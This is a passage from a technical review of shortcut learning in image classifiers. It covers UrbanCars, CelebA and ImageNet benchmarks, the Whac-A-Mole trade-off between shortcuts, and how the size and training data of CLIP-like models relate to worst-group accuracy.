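UrbanCars excludes scenes in which a detector found people, cars or any of the second objects, so a street scene should not contain a stray traffic light. The car labels seem to contain one mistake, since they class the Aston Martin V8 Vantage convertible as a country car and the coupé as an urban one.

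In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of the pictures, and so does the second object. Within each car type, the two matches are independent, so both hold in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pictures. Two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups. *GRIT* (2025), which presents a method for training on pairs of images that differ only in a spurious attribute, lists the group sizes:

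| Background | Second object | Share of training set | Training images per car type | Test images per car type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 | 125 |
| Mismatched | Matches | 4.75% | 190 | 125 |
| Matches | Mismatched | 4.75% | 190 | 125 |
| Mismatched | Mismatched | 0.25% | 10 | 125 |

### Three gaps instead of one worst group

The worst group is usually one where both the background and the second object are mismatched, so worst-group accuracy is a poor measure of each shortcut separately. Li and colleagues therefore use a different baseline, the average accuracy across groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data. The background gap is the accuracy on pictures where only the background is mismatched, minus that average. The object gap is the same difference for pictures where only the second object is mismatched, and a third gap covers pictures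 where both are.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.6%. It was right on 82% of the cars with only a mismatched background (a gap of −15.3 points) and 86% of those with only a mismatched object (−11.2 points). When both were mismatched, its accuracy fell to 28% (−69.2 points), far worse than guessing. When only one is mismatched, the other shortcut usually still leads the model to the right answer.

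Alavi measured a worst-group accuracy of 70.4% for CLIP ViT-B/16 on zero-shot classification of UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues found almost no relation between model size and this score across 194 models.

### Suppressing one shortcut strengthens the other

Li and colleagues then trained the network with group DRO, which minimises the worst group's error. They used labels for either both attributes or only one.

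| Training | Average | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |

With background labels alone, the background gap almost closed but the object gap more than doubled. With object labels alone, the reverse happened. The researchers named the effect after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The effect also appeared in three other methods that use group labels. The most extreme case was training on equal numbers of images from each group with only the objects labelled, which widened the background gap to −60.2 points.

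Methods that guess the groups had a related problem. JTT ("just train twice") trains a network briefly, then trains a second one that sees the first one's errors 100 times as often. When the first network trained for one pass through the data, the second had a background gap of −8.1 and an object gap of −13.3. When the first trained for two passes, the gaps were −23.3 and −5.3. The first network learns the two shortcuts at different speeds, so its errors at any one moment are a poor guide to both. After one pass, its answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of the evenly split validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two, both figures were around 71%.

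Li and colleagues' own method closed most of each of the three gaps, leaving −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9. It trains separate final classifiers on original pictures, pictures with swapped backgrounds and pictures with swapped objects, then weights their outputs by a prediction of which kind of picture the input is. But the user has to know both shortcuts and be able to edit them in the pictures.

### A watermark in ImageNet

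The same researchers found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the validation photographs of cartons has one. When the researchers put a semi-transparent Chinese watermark on every validation photograph, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 points on cartons. When the watermark used simpler Chinese characters, overall accuracy fell by only 6 points.

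Zero-shot CLIP models gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, and the researchers also found watermarked cartons in LAION's web images. But ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so 12 points is six photographs. The watermark also lowered the overall accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 by 4.4 points, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so confusion with cartons can't explain most of that loss. The characters may have hidden part of the object.

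Here too, there were signs that one shortcut was replacing another. Retraining a ResNet-50's last layer on photographs with altered textures or replaced backgrounds increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points. Both edits leave the watermark visible, so the effect is plausible, but the six-point difference amounts to only three photographs.

The comparison also included ImageNet-9, a set of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. When the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class, accuracy fell by 3.7 points for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 6.5 points for a supervised ViT-L/16. But on CounterAnimal, the supervised models had looked less dependent on the background than CLIP.

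### Cues that add up

Alavi explains the trade between shortcuts with a simple model. Each cue in a picture points to one of two labels, and cue k points to the right one with probability pₖ. If the classes are equally common and the cues are independent once the label is known, the evidence from the cues adds up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{urban}\mid x)}{P(\text{country}\mid x)}=\sum_k z_k\,\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

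Here zₖ is +1 if cue k points to "urban" and −1 if it points to "country". The weight of a cue is thus the log-odds that it agrees with the label. A linear classifier trained on unlimited data with the usual logistic loss learns exactly these weights.

Suppose the car indicates the correct label 93% of the time, because some body types are hard to tell apart. Its weight is log(0.93/0.07) = 2.59. A shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, more than the car's. The table gives the sum for pictures in which the car indicates the correct label. A positive sum means a correct answer.

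| Picture | Model uses all three cues | Model ignores the background | Model ignores both shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 8.48 | 5.53 | 2.59 |
| Only background mismatched | 2.59 | 5.53 | 2.59 |
| Only object mismatched | 2.59 | −0.36 | 2.59 |
| Both mismatched | −3.30 | −0.36 | 2.59 |

In a picture of a sedan in an alley with a cow next to it, the alley and the cow cancel out at first, so the car determines the model's answer. Once the model stops using the alley, the cow outweighs the car. The model now gets two kinds of picture wrong instead of one, although the lowest sum has improved from −3.30 to −0.36.

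Under the rule, ignoring another shortcut can never reduce worst-group accuracy. It can still harm a group whose sum was positive but no larger than the weight of the ignored cue. The harm also depends on how reliable the car is. If the car were 96% reliable, its weight would be 3.18, which is 0.23 more than the cow's. The model could then classify every group correctly by ignoring only the background, so a model doesn't always have to give up all its shortcuts.

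### How well the rule held

The rule assumes a linear classifier, independent cues and training that randomises the suppressed cue in every picture. In simulations where only half the training examples had a randomised cue, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Deep networks also learn their own features and may not combine cues by adding them.

Alavi first tested a small network on photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. One prediction failed. Where the network already ignored every mismatched cue, suppressing another should have made no difference, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The animals were hard to recognise, and the remaining shortcuts had apparently been helping the network get some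 answers right.

The second test added a watermark to Waterbirds that matched the class in 90% of training images, while the background matched in the usual 95%. Making an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 ignore the background lowered its accuracy on images where only the watermark was mismatched from 97.3% to 93.5%. Making it ignore the watermark lowered its accuracy on images where only the background was mismatched from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when the network ignored the background, 85.8% when it ignored the watermark, and 98.2% when it ignored both. Across all such steps, 12 of 16 group accuracies changed clearly, all in the predicted direction. The predicted directions were also correct for CLIP ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned and with a linear probe. Under the simple rule, whole groups would go from right to wrong, but the actual losses were about five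 points, presumably because some birds are much easier to recognise than others.

This experiment also compares CLIP with supervised pretraining more fairly than the earlier Waterbirds results did, because Alavi fine-tuned both models with the same recipe. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 81.4% for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 81.9% for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet labels. The supervised result varied by more than five points between runs, so a small difference could still exist.

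The evidence from UrbanCars is less direct. Ordinary training on a rebuilt version of the dataset gave a background gap of −8.3 and an object gap of −10.1. JTT reduced the background gap to −1.2 but widened the object gap to −16.4. This is the same trade-off that Li and colleagues found, but it isn't a strict test of the rule, because JTT changes how often the network trains on each picture rather than randomising one cue.

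### Training on edited pictures

Alavi trains a network to ignore a cue by changing the cue at random in every training picture and keeping the label. This is easy on UrbanCars because the car, object and background are separate layers. With exact edits of both shortcuts, all three gaps were close to zero and worst-group accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training and 80.5% for group DRO.

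Ordinary photographs have no separate layers, so an image generator has to make the edits and a second model has to check them. Suppose the generator turns a pickup into a sedan while repainting the road, and the checker accepts the result. The network then trains on a sedan labelled "country". If a share δ of the training pictures has such errors, the reliability of the car as a cue falls from p to

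$$p_\delta=p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta$$

Wrong edits do the most harm when the model still has another shortcut to use. If the car is 96% reliable and the model can still use a shortcut that is 95% reliable, p_δ must stay above 95%, so only about 1% of the edits can be wrong. If the edits randomise both shortcuts, p_δ only has to stay above 50%, so almost any share of wrong edits below half is acceptable.

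Alavi checked this on Waterbirds with the watermark by swapping the bird in 5% of the edits. When the edits randomised only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% reached by ordinary training. The theory originally predicted a tolerance of 10%. Correcting for the unequal class sizes reduced this to 3%, which fits the results better, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the results.

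Generated edits on UrbanCars gave an average worst-group accuracy of 72.0%, 22 points below exact edits, and the three runs ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%. As on Waterbirds, the edits failed to change the shortcut more often than they damaged the car, which a mask protected. Only 28% to 43% of the test edits that the checker accepted switched the background to the other type, although some were not meant to. Repainting the background often removed the second object as well. In one set of runs, the object gap shrank to −2.8 while the background gap grew to −12.1, wider than after ordinary training. The edits had suppressed the object shortcut, which they were not aimed at, and the network relied more on the background.

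CLIP can be poor at checking such edits. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network learned to edit the watermarked Waterbirds images, and CLIP accepted 92.2% of the edits that had altered the bird.

### What one labelled attribute cannot show

In Li and colleagues' experiments, replacing ordinary training with group DRO using background labels lowered accuracy on cars where only the second object was mismatched from 86.5% to 69.1%. A test that labelled only backgrounds, on pictures whose second objects matched the car 95% of the time, would have hidden this loss because such cars would have been rare and not labelled as such. The published gaps imply that this test would have shown accuracy rising from about 80% to 89% on mismatched backgrounds and falling only from 99% to 96% on matching ones, so the change in training would have looked successful.

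A method that raises the standard Waterbirds score may have made the model rely on the bird or on some other cue that nobody labelled, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Changing one cue at a time can also miss a shortcut. Alavi trained a network on pictures with eight shortcuts, and randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of its answers, because the other seven still indicated the same answer. A search based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the network's score, before it is converted to an answer, found all eight in every run.

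Labelling more attributes quickly leaves some groups with too few examples. If UrbanCars had a third shortcut as strong as its existing two, on average only one of its 8,000 training images would have all three mismatched. A composed test set can still have the same number of images in every group.

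## 194 vision-language models on CelebA and UrbanCars: the effect of model size and training data

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 public vision-language models (paired image and text encoders such as CLIP) to see whether larger models, or models trained on more data, rely less on shortcuts. They used UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes, and CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute.

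### Blond hair and gender in CelebA

*ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of CelebA's four groups:

| Group | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,962 |

In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues was least accurate on blond men, at 41.1%.

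Gender is a weaker shortcut in CelebA than the background is in Waterbirds. Labelling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right for 55% of the training photographs, while labelling everyone not blond would be right for 85%. Gender helps only in combination with the hair. Suppose a photograph shows hair that could be blond or light brown, and such hair is four times as common among people labelled blond as among others. With the training proportions, a woman with this hair has a 56% chance of being labelled blond, and a man has an 8% chance. A classifier that minimises its average error will therefore answer "blond" for the woman and "not blond" for the man, so it will miss many blond men.

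*HSFM* (2026) also uses a version of CelebA with a stronger link between gender and hair color. Its training set has 5,000 photographs each of blond women and non-blond men, but only 100 each of blond men and non-blond women, so gender alone predicts the label 98% of the time.

### How precise and how accurate the CelebA scores are

The network correctly classified 74 of the 180 photographs of blond men, or 41.1%. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, and would be about 5 points for a score of 85%. The real uncertainty is larger because CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so the 180 photographs may show far fewer than 180 men.

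The hair labels are also unreliable. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 of the photographs, and the two disagreed about blond hair in 101. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA. In 112 pairs, only one copy was labeled "blond". Those 112 labels are 7% of all the "blond" labels in the duplicates.

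Such labelling mistakes affect rare groups most. If the labellers wrongly marked 0.5% of the men who aren't blond as blond, about 38 of the 180 "blond men" in the test set would be mislabelled, and a perfect classifier would score only 79% on that group.

Errors in the gender labels can shift the score in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues checked 500 photographs labelled male and judged 4.2% of the labels wrong. At that rate, about 320 of the test photographs labelled male would show women. If a fifth of these women are blond, the same share as among the other women in the test set, they would account for about 65 of the 180 "blond men". A model that readily calls women blond would classify these photographs correctly, which would hide some of its errors on men. The estimate is very rough, and only 12 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs had conflicting gender labels, so the errors are either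 rarer than estimated or the same in both copies.

The gender label is a single yes-or-no attribute called "Male", so it can't represent people who are neither men nor women. A labelling company assigned it, and Wu and colleagues found no published account of how. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that CelebA's gender and age labels are often wrong and calls many of its categories subjective or harmful. Gender also correlates with make-up and hair length in these photographs, so we can't tell from a low score for blond men which of these properties the model uses.

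### The 194 models and their prompts

Sarridis and colleagues tested almost every model in OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-like models. The 194 models belong to 16 families, have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. All classified the test images zero-shot.

For UrbanCars, the researchers used prompts of the form "a photo of a … car", filling the gap with "compact", "sports" or "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" or "pickup" for country cars. They avoided "urban" and "country" because these words also describe the backgrounds. The country cars include vans, which none of the prompts covers. The CelebA prompts included four shades of blond and eight alternatives, such as "auburn", "grey" and "bald".

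The models did much better at recognizing blond hair than the network trained on CelebA. Apart from those trained on very small datasets, their worst-group accuracy was typically between 70% and 87%. They had not learned the link between gender and hair color from CelebA's training photographs, where only 2% of men are blond, although web images may contain a similar one.

### Size and accuracy across all the models

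The researchers measured how closely each design choice goes with accuracy, using Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the models on both quantities and compares the two orders:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

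| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Larger models are usually better on ImageNet, but on UrbanCars, model size and worst-group accuracy are almost unrelated. This result depends partly on the prompts. When the researchers repeated the test with 80 prompt templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

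ImageNet accuracy also correlates only weakly with performance on UrbanCars (0.27). Three models that score between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet have worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. With 125 test images per group, each score has a margin of error of six to eight points, so the 55-point range is too large to be due to chance. Only six of the 194 models are among the top 20 on both UrbanCars and CelebA.

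Sarridis and colleagues also split the UrbanCars images by whether the background and the second object match the car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both matched, 0.49 when only the background was mismatched, 0.25 when only the second object was mismatched, and 0.16 when both were. They suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps when the context agrees with the car but is unreliable when it doesn't. The 0.49 doesn't fit this explanation well, because larger models did better on mismatched backgrounds almost as consistently as on matching ones, and only a mismatched second object seems to weaken the benefit of size much.

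All four correlations are higher than the 0.05 for the worst group. A general tendency to predict one class could explain the difference, as it can on Waterbirds. A larger model may recognise cars better overall but predict "urban" too often, which would lower its accuracy on country cars and therefore in its worst group.

### Models that differ only in size

A correlation across all public models can't isolate the effect of size, because developers usually train their largest models on more and better-filtered data and at a higher resolution. Sarridis and colleagues therefore looked for sets of models with the same family, training data, resolution and patch size, and found 11. In the table, the sizes from smallest to largest are B (base), L (large), H (huge), g (giant) and bigG, and "g-opt" is the largest SigLIP 2 model. CLIPA is a variant of CLIP.

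| Family and training data | Image width (pixels) | Sizes | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 224 | H, bigG | 46.1, 52.0 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 378 | H, bigG | 76.8, 31.2 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
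| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | L, H, bigG | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L | 61.6, 36.8 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L | 67.2, 56.8 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L, g-opt | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L, g-opt | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 512 | B, L | 77.6, 52.0 |

These sets contain 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. On ImageNet, the larger model scored 2.63 points higher on average and was better in 25 of the 26 pairs. On CelebA, it scored 0.56 points lower on average, so the correlation of 0.48 probably reflects differences other than size between small and large models. On UrbanCars, it scored 4.22 points lower on average, but it was better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and equal in one.

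The average loss on UrbanCars comes mainly from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models. In their nine pairs, the larger model scored 14.9 points lower than the smaller one on average, while in the other 17 pairs it scored 1.5 points higher. All five L versions do worse than the corresponding B version, by an average of 30 points, and both g-opt versions do better than the corresponding L version. So the table doesn't support a general rule that larger models rely more on shortcuts.

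The differences also vary so much that their average, −4.22, is within one standard error of zero. Even that standard error is calculated as if the pairs were independent, although many share a model.

Some of the large jumps may come from the prompts, which had a large effect on zero-shot scores on Waterbirds too. A larger model usually has a different text encoder as well as a different image encoder, so the same prompts may affect it differently. Sarridis and colleagues report only the overall correlations for the 80 templates, so it is unclear whether the 26 differences would be similar with other prompts.

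### More data and filtered data

Training data seemed to matter more than model size. The table shows average scores for models trained on ten of the datasets.

| Training data | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| WebLI-10B | 75.9% | 84.7% | 63.2% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
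| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| LAION-400M | 67.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| CommonPool-13M | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |

The correlation between data size and UrbanCars accuracy is partly due to the smallest datasets. Models trained on 13 million pairs get 3.8% on ImageNet, so their low UrbanCars scores probably reflect poor recognition of cars more than reliance on shortcuts. Size makes little visible difference among the larger datasets. Six of those in the table range from 400 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and all six have averages between 60% and 63%.

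#### The 25-point difference

To examine the effect of filtering, Sarridis and colleagues compare models trained on DFNDR-2B with models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. The datasets are similar in size, but the UrbanCars average is 78.7% for DFNDR-2B and 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B. The researchers attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone.

But CommonCrawl-2.5B is probably curated too. Hugging Face's *metaclip h14 fullcc2.5b*, the model card for a public model trained on 2.5 billion CommonCrawl pairs, cites a paper about data curation as the model's source. OpenCLIP's *list pretrained* also labels the "fullcc" weights as MetaCLIP, a family that Sarridis and colleagues themselves describe as trained on curated data.

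The averages also cover different networks. CommonCrawl-2.5B's average is low partly because its L and H models scored 48.0% and 26.8%. With the same small network (CLIP ViT-B/32), worst-group accuracy was 69.2% for CommonCrawl-2.5B, 70.4% for DataComp-1B and 66.0% for LAION-2B.

DFNDR-2B combines filtering with "dataset reinforcement", which adds captions and training targets generated by other models. DFN-2B is filtered but not reinforced, and its average of 62.8% is almost the same as LAION-2B's 62.2%. Most of DFNDR-2B's advantage may therefore come from the reinforcement or from the networks trained on the dataset.

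Comparing DataComp-1B with CommonPool-1B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as its unfiltered counterpart, is no clearer. Both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, but DataComp-1B is 28 points better on CelebA. The CommonPool label is also unreliable, because the OpenCLIP GitHub discussion *datasets for pretrained models* lists CommonPool models with "image", "text" and "basic" in their names, which refer to different filters.

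#### Filtered data and social bias

Filtering can also have a cost. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how much closer the embeddings of one social group lie to pleasant words or pictures than those of another group. For an embedding w, with A the pleasant items and B the unpleasant ones, they compute

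$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and then the difference between two groups X and Y:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

If X contains pictures of young people and Y contains pictures of old people, a positive d means the model places young people closer to pleasant things.

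The researchers then fitted one regression with parameter count, architecture, dataset and dataset size, so each estimate controls for the other factors. The dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, and the architecture had little effect. Models trained on filtered datasets tended to show more bias, especially when the filter was a neural network. Ghate and colleagues point out that such filters are designed to improve performance on tasks like ImageNet, which does not make a dataset fairer.

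This test measures distances between embeddings, so it doesn't show whether a model would use gender to predict hair colour. On CelebA, results for network-filtered data are mixed, averaging 86.2% for DFN-5B but 73.3% for DFN-2B. The training data that works best for car backgrounds may not work best for people.

### Patch size and image resolution

In a vision transformer, smaller patches preserve more detail, which might help the model separate the object from its surroundings. Across seven matched comparisons, Sarridis and colleagues found that increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average but raised it by 1.6 points on CelebA.

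On UrbanCars, models trained on about 400 million image-text pairs lost 14 to 22 points with larger patches. Of the four comparisons with more training data, three showed losses of less than two points. In the fourth, which used DataComp-1B, the model with larger patches scored 9.2 points higher. It also scored 4.5 points higher on ImageNet, where larger patches usually hurt, so the two models probably differ in something besides patch size.

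On COVAR, the set of ImageNet photographs with repainted backgrounds, Agarwal and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern. For models trained on DataComp-1B, the background caused 14.2% of errors with 16-pixel patches and 23.6% with 32-pixel patches. For OpenAI's models, which had the largest loss on UrbanCars, it caused 15.6% with 16-pixel patches and 14.0% with 32-pixel patches. They recommend smaller patches, but the OpenAI result doesn't support that as a general rule. On CounterAnimal, accuracy dropped less with 16-pixel patches for every training dataset that had models with both patch sizes.

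Higher resolution made less difference. In 25 matched comparisons, higher resolution raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points on UrbanCars and lowered it by 0.3 points on CelebA. Raising the image width of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 224 to 336 pixels reduced the drop on CounterAnimal from 15.1 to 13.2 points. It also reduced the share of background-driven errors on COVAR from 17.1% to 15.3%.

### Why CounterAnimal seemed to favour larger models

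Wang and colleagues concluded from CounterAnimal that larger CLIP models are more robust and that more data alone doesn't help. Sarridis and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in 2026. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues tested only about 20 CLIP models. But the benchmarks also give conflicting results for models of the same sizes trained on the same data, such as the three CLIP models in the table, which were all trained on LAION-2B.

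| Model | CounterAnimal drop (points) | COVAR errors driven by background | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 | 16.9% | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 | 16.4% | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 | 17.8% | 87.6% | 78.4% |

ViT-H has a smaller drop than ViT-L on CounterAnimal but is 24 points worse on UrbanCars. On COVAR, the three models are about equal.

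The choice of measure explains part of this. The drop on CounterAnimal gets smaller when a model makes fewer errors of every kind. ViT-L misclassifies 17.8% of the easy photographs and 33.7% of the hard ones, while ViT-bigG misclassifies 12.4% and 23.0%. Both error rates are about 1.9 times as high on the hard photographs. The larger model is better at recognising animals, but by this ratio it is no less affected by the change from easy to hard photographs. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions still hold with "effective robustness", a measure that takes overall accuracy into account, so the answer depends on how one adjusts for accuracy.

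The number of shortcuts may matter too. CounterAnimal groups its photographs by background only, and larger models also tended to do better on UrbanCars when only the background was mismatched, so the two benchmarks' results on backgrounds differ less than the worst-group scores suggest. No one has tested the same cars in natural photographs with both attributes recorded, so it is unknown whether pasted pictures affect large and small models differently.

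The disagreement about data size is easier to resolve because Wang and colleagues compared datasets of at least 400 million pairs, and in that range the UrbanCars averages also show little benefit from more data.

Both studies favour curated data, but on CounterAnimal the evidence for it has the same weakness as that for larger models. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp loses 9.4 points of accuracy from the easy photographs to the hard ones, and one trained on LAION-2B loses 16.0, but both make about 1.9 times as many errors on the hard photographs as on the easy ones. Curated data therefore clearly produces more accurate models, but it is less clear that it makes them depend less on the background.

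### What comparisons of public models leave open

Many of the 194 models share a dataset, a developer or most of their training, so they are not independent observations, and the correlations are less certain than the number of models suggests. Even models in the matched sets can differ in ways that Sarridis and colleagues did not control for, such as how long they trained. There is also usually only one model for each combination of size and data, so the public models are not enough to rule out large differences between training runs. If changing the random seed could move the UrbanCars score by 20 points, many of the differences in the size table would not be evidence of an effect of size.

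Measuring the effect of filtering would require training the same network for the same number of steps on filtered and unfiltered versions of one dataset, with several random seeds for each. DataComp was designed for this kind of controlled comparison. Measuring the effect of model size would require the same precautions, along with several sets of prompts and separate scores for each class and attribute.

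## ImageNet classes: finding shortcuts that nobody had listed

Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars test for shortcuts that researchers already suspected. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and nobody can say in advance what tends to appear alongside each one, so researchers have developed ways to search for shortcuts. The earliest methods require the user to name a suspected shortcut. In later methods, an object detector or the network itself supplies the candidates, and people only judge them.

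### Swapping backgrounds: ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 to test one suspected shortcut, the background. They merged some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. Then they pasted the objects onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the change of background. This background gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine classes.

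The researchers also searched many backgrounds for the worst one for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. Because the researchers deliberately looked for the worst cases, this figure is weak evidence of how often backgrounds mislead the network in ordinary photographs.

The background matters more when the object is small. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) resized ImageNet objects and pasted them onto either their original background, with the hole filled in, or a random one. They tested a CLIP ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, accuracy was 71.3% on the original background and 46.4% on a random one. When it filled a sixteenth, accuracy was 44.8% and 7.2%. Part of the drop may come from the editing, because the objects were rectangular crops, and the original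 background left in each crop stands out more against a random one.

ImageNet-9 can't reveal a shortcut specific to one narrow class. If a feeder in the image makes a network label a sparrow "hummingbird", the answer still counts as correct, because both belong to its bird class.

### Adding noise: Salient ImageNet

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, looked for shortcuts among the neurons of a ResNet-50. They used one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks are easier to interpret. For each class, they picked the five neurons that best predicted it. Five crowd workers then looked at the images that most activated each neuron, with heat maps showing which parts activated it, and voted on whether the neuron responded to the object, something next to it or the background. The workers judged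 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs spurious, across 357 classes.

The test adds noise to part of a picture and measures how much accuracy falls. An earlier version put noise on the regions marked as spurious, but those markings were less reliable. When workers checked whether a neuron's heat maps showed the same thing across 15 more images, they confirmed 96.5% of the core pairs and only 86.8% of the spurious ones. Singla and colleagues therefore put noise on everything outside the core region, and in a separate run on the core region itself. They combine the two accuracies, a_C and a_S, into a "relative core sensitivity":

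$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Here ā is the average of the two accuracies, and the denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. A high score should mean that the model depends mainly on the object. The table gives the score multiplied by 100. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2.

| Model | No noise | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | RCS |
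|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 46 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 27 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 70.0% | 34 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 28 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 14 |

CLIP's two vision transformers had the lowest scores of all 42 models, and Singla and colleagues conclude that they are highly susceptible to spurious features. The separate accuracies give this conclusion less support. Noise outside the core lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 7 points, slightly less than it lowered the supervised ResNet-50's. CLIP's score is lower because noise on the core reduced its accuracy by only 18 points, compared with 35 for the ResNet-50. CLIP may have relied on the background when the core was noisy, or it may be better at recognising objects through noise.

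The two ResNet-50s are a closer comparison. Noise on the core lowered their accuracy by similar amounts, but noise outside it lowered CLIP's accuracy by 13 points and the supervised network's by 8. The supervised network still had an advantage, because it had almost certainly trained on the test images. Salient ImageNet's training and test parts together contain 1,281,167 images, exactly as many as ImageNet's training set.

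### Photographs of the shortcut alone: Spurious ImageNet

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looked for features that are enough on their own to make a network predict a class, such as a feeder that leads it to predict "hummingbird" when no bird is present. A drop in accuracy when noise covers the feeder does not show that the feeder alone has this effect.

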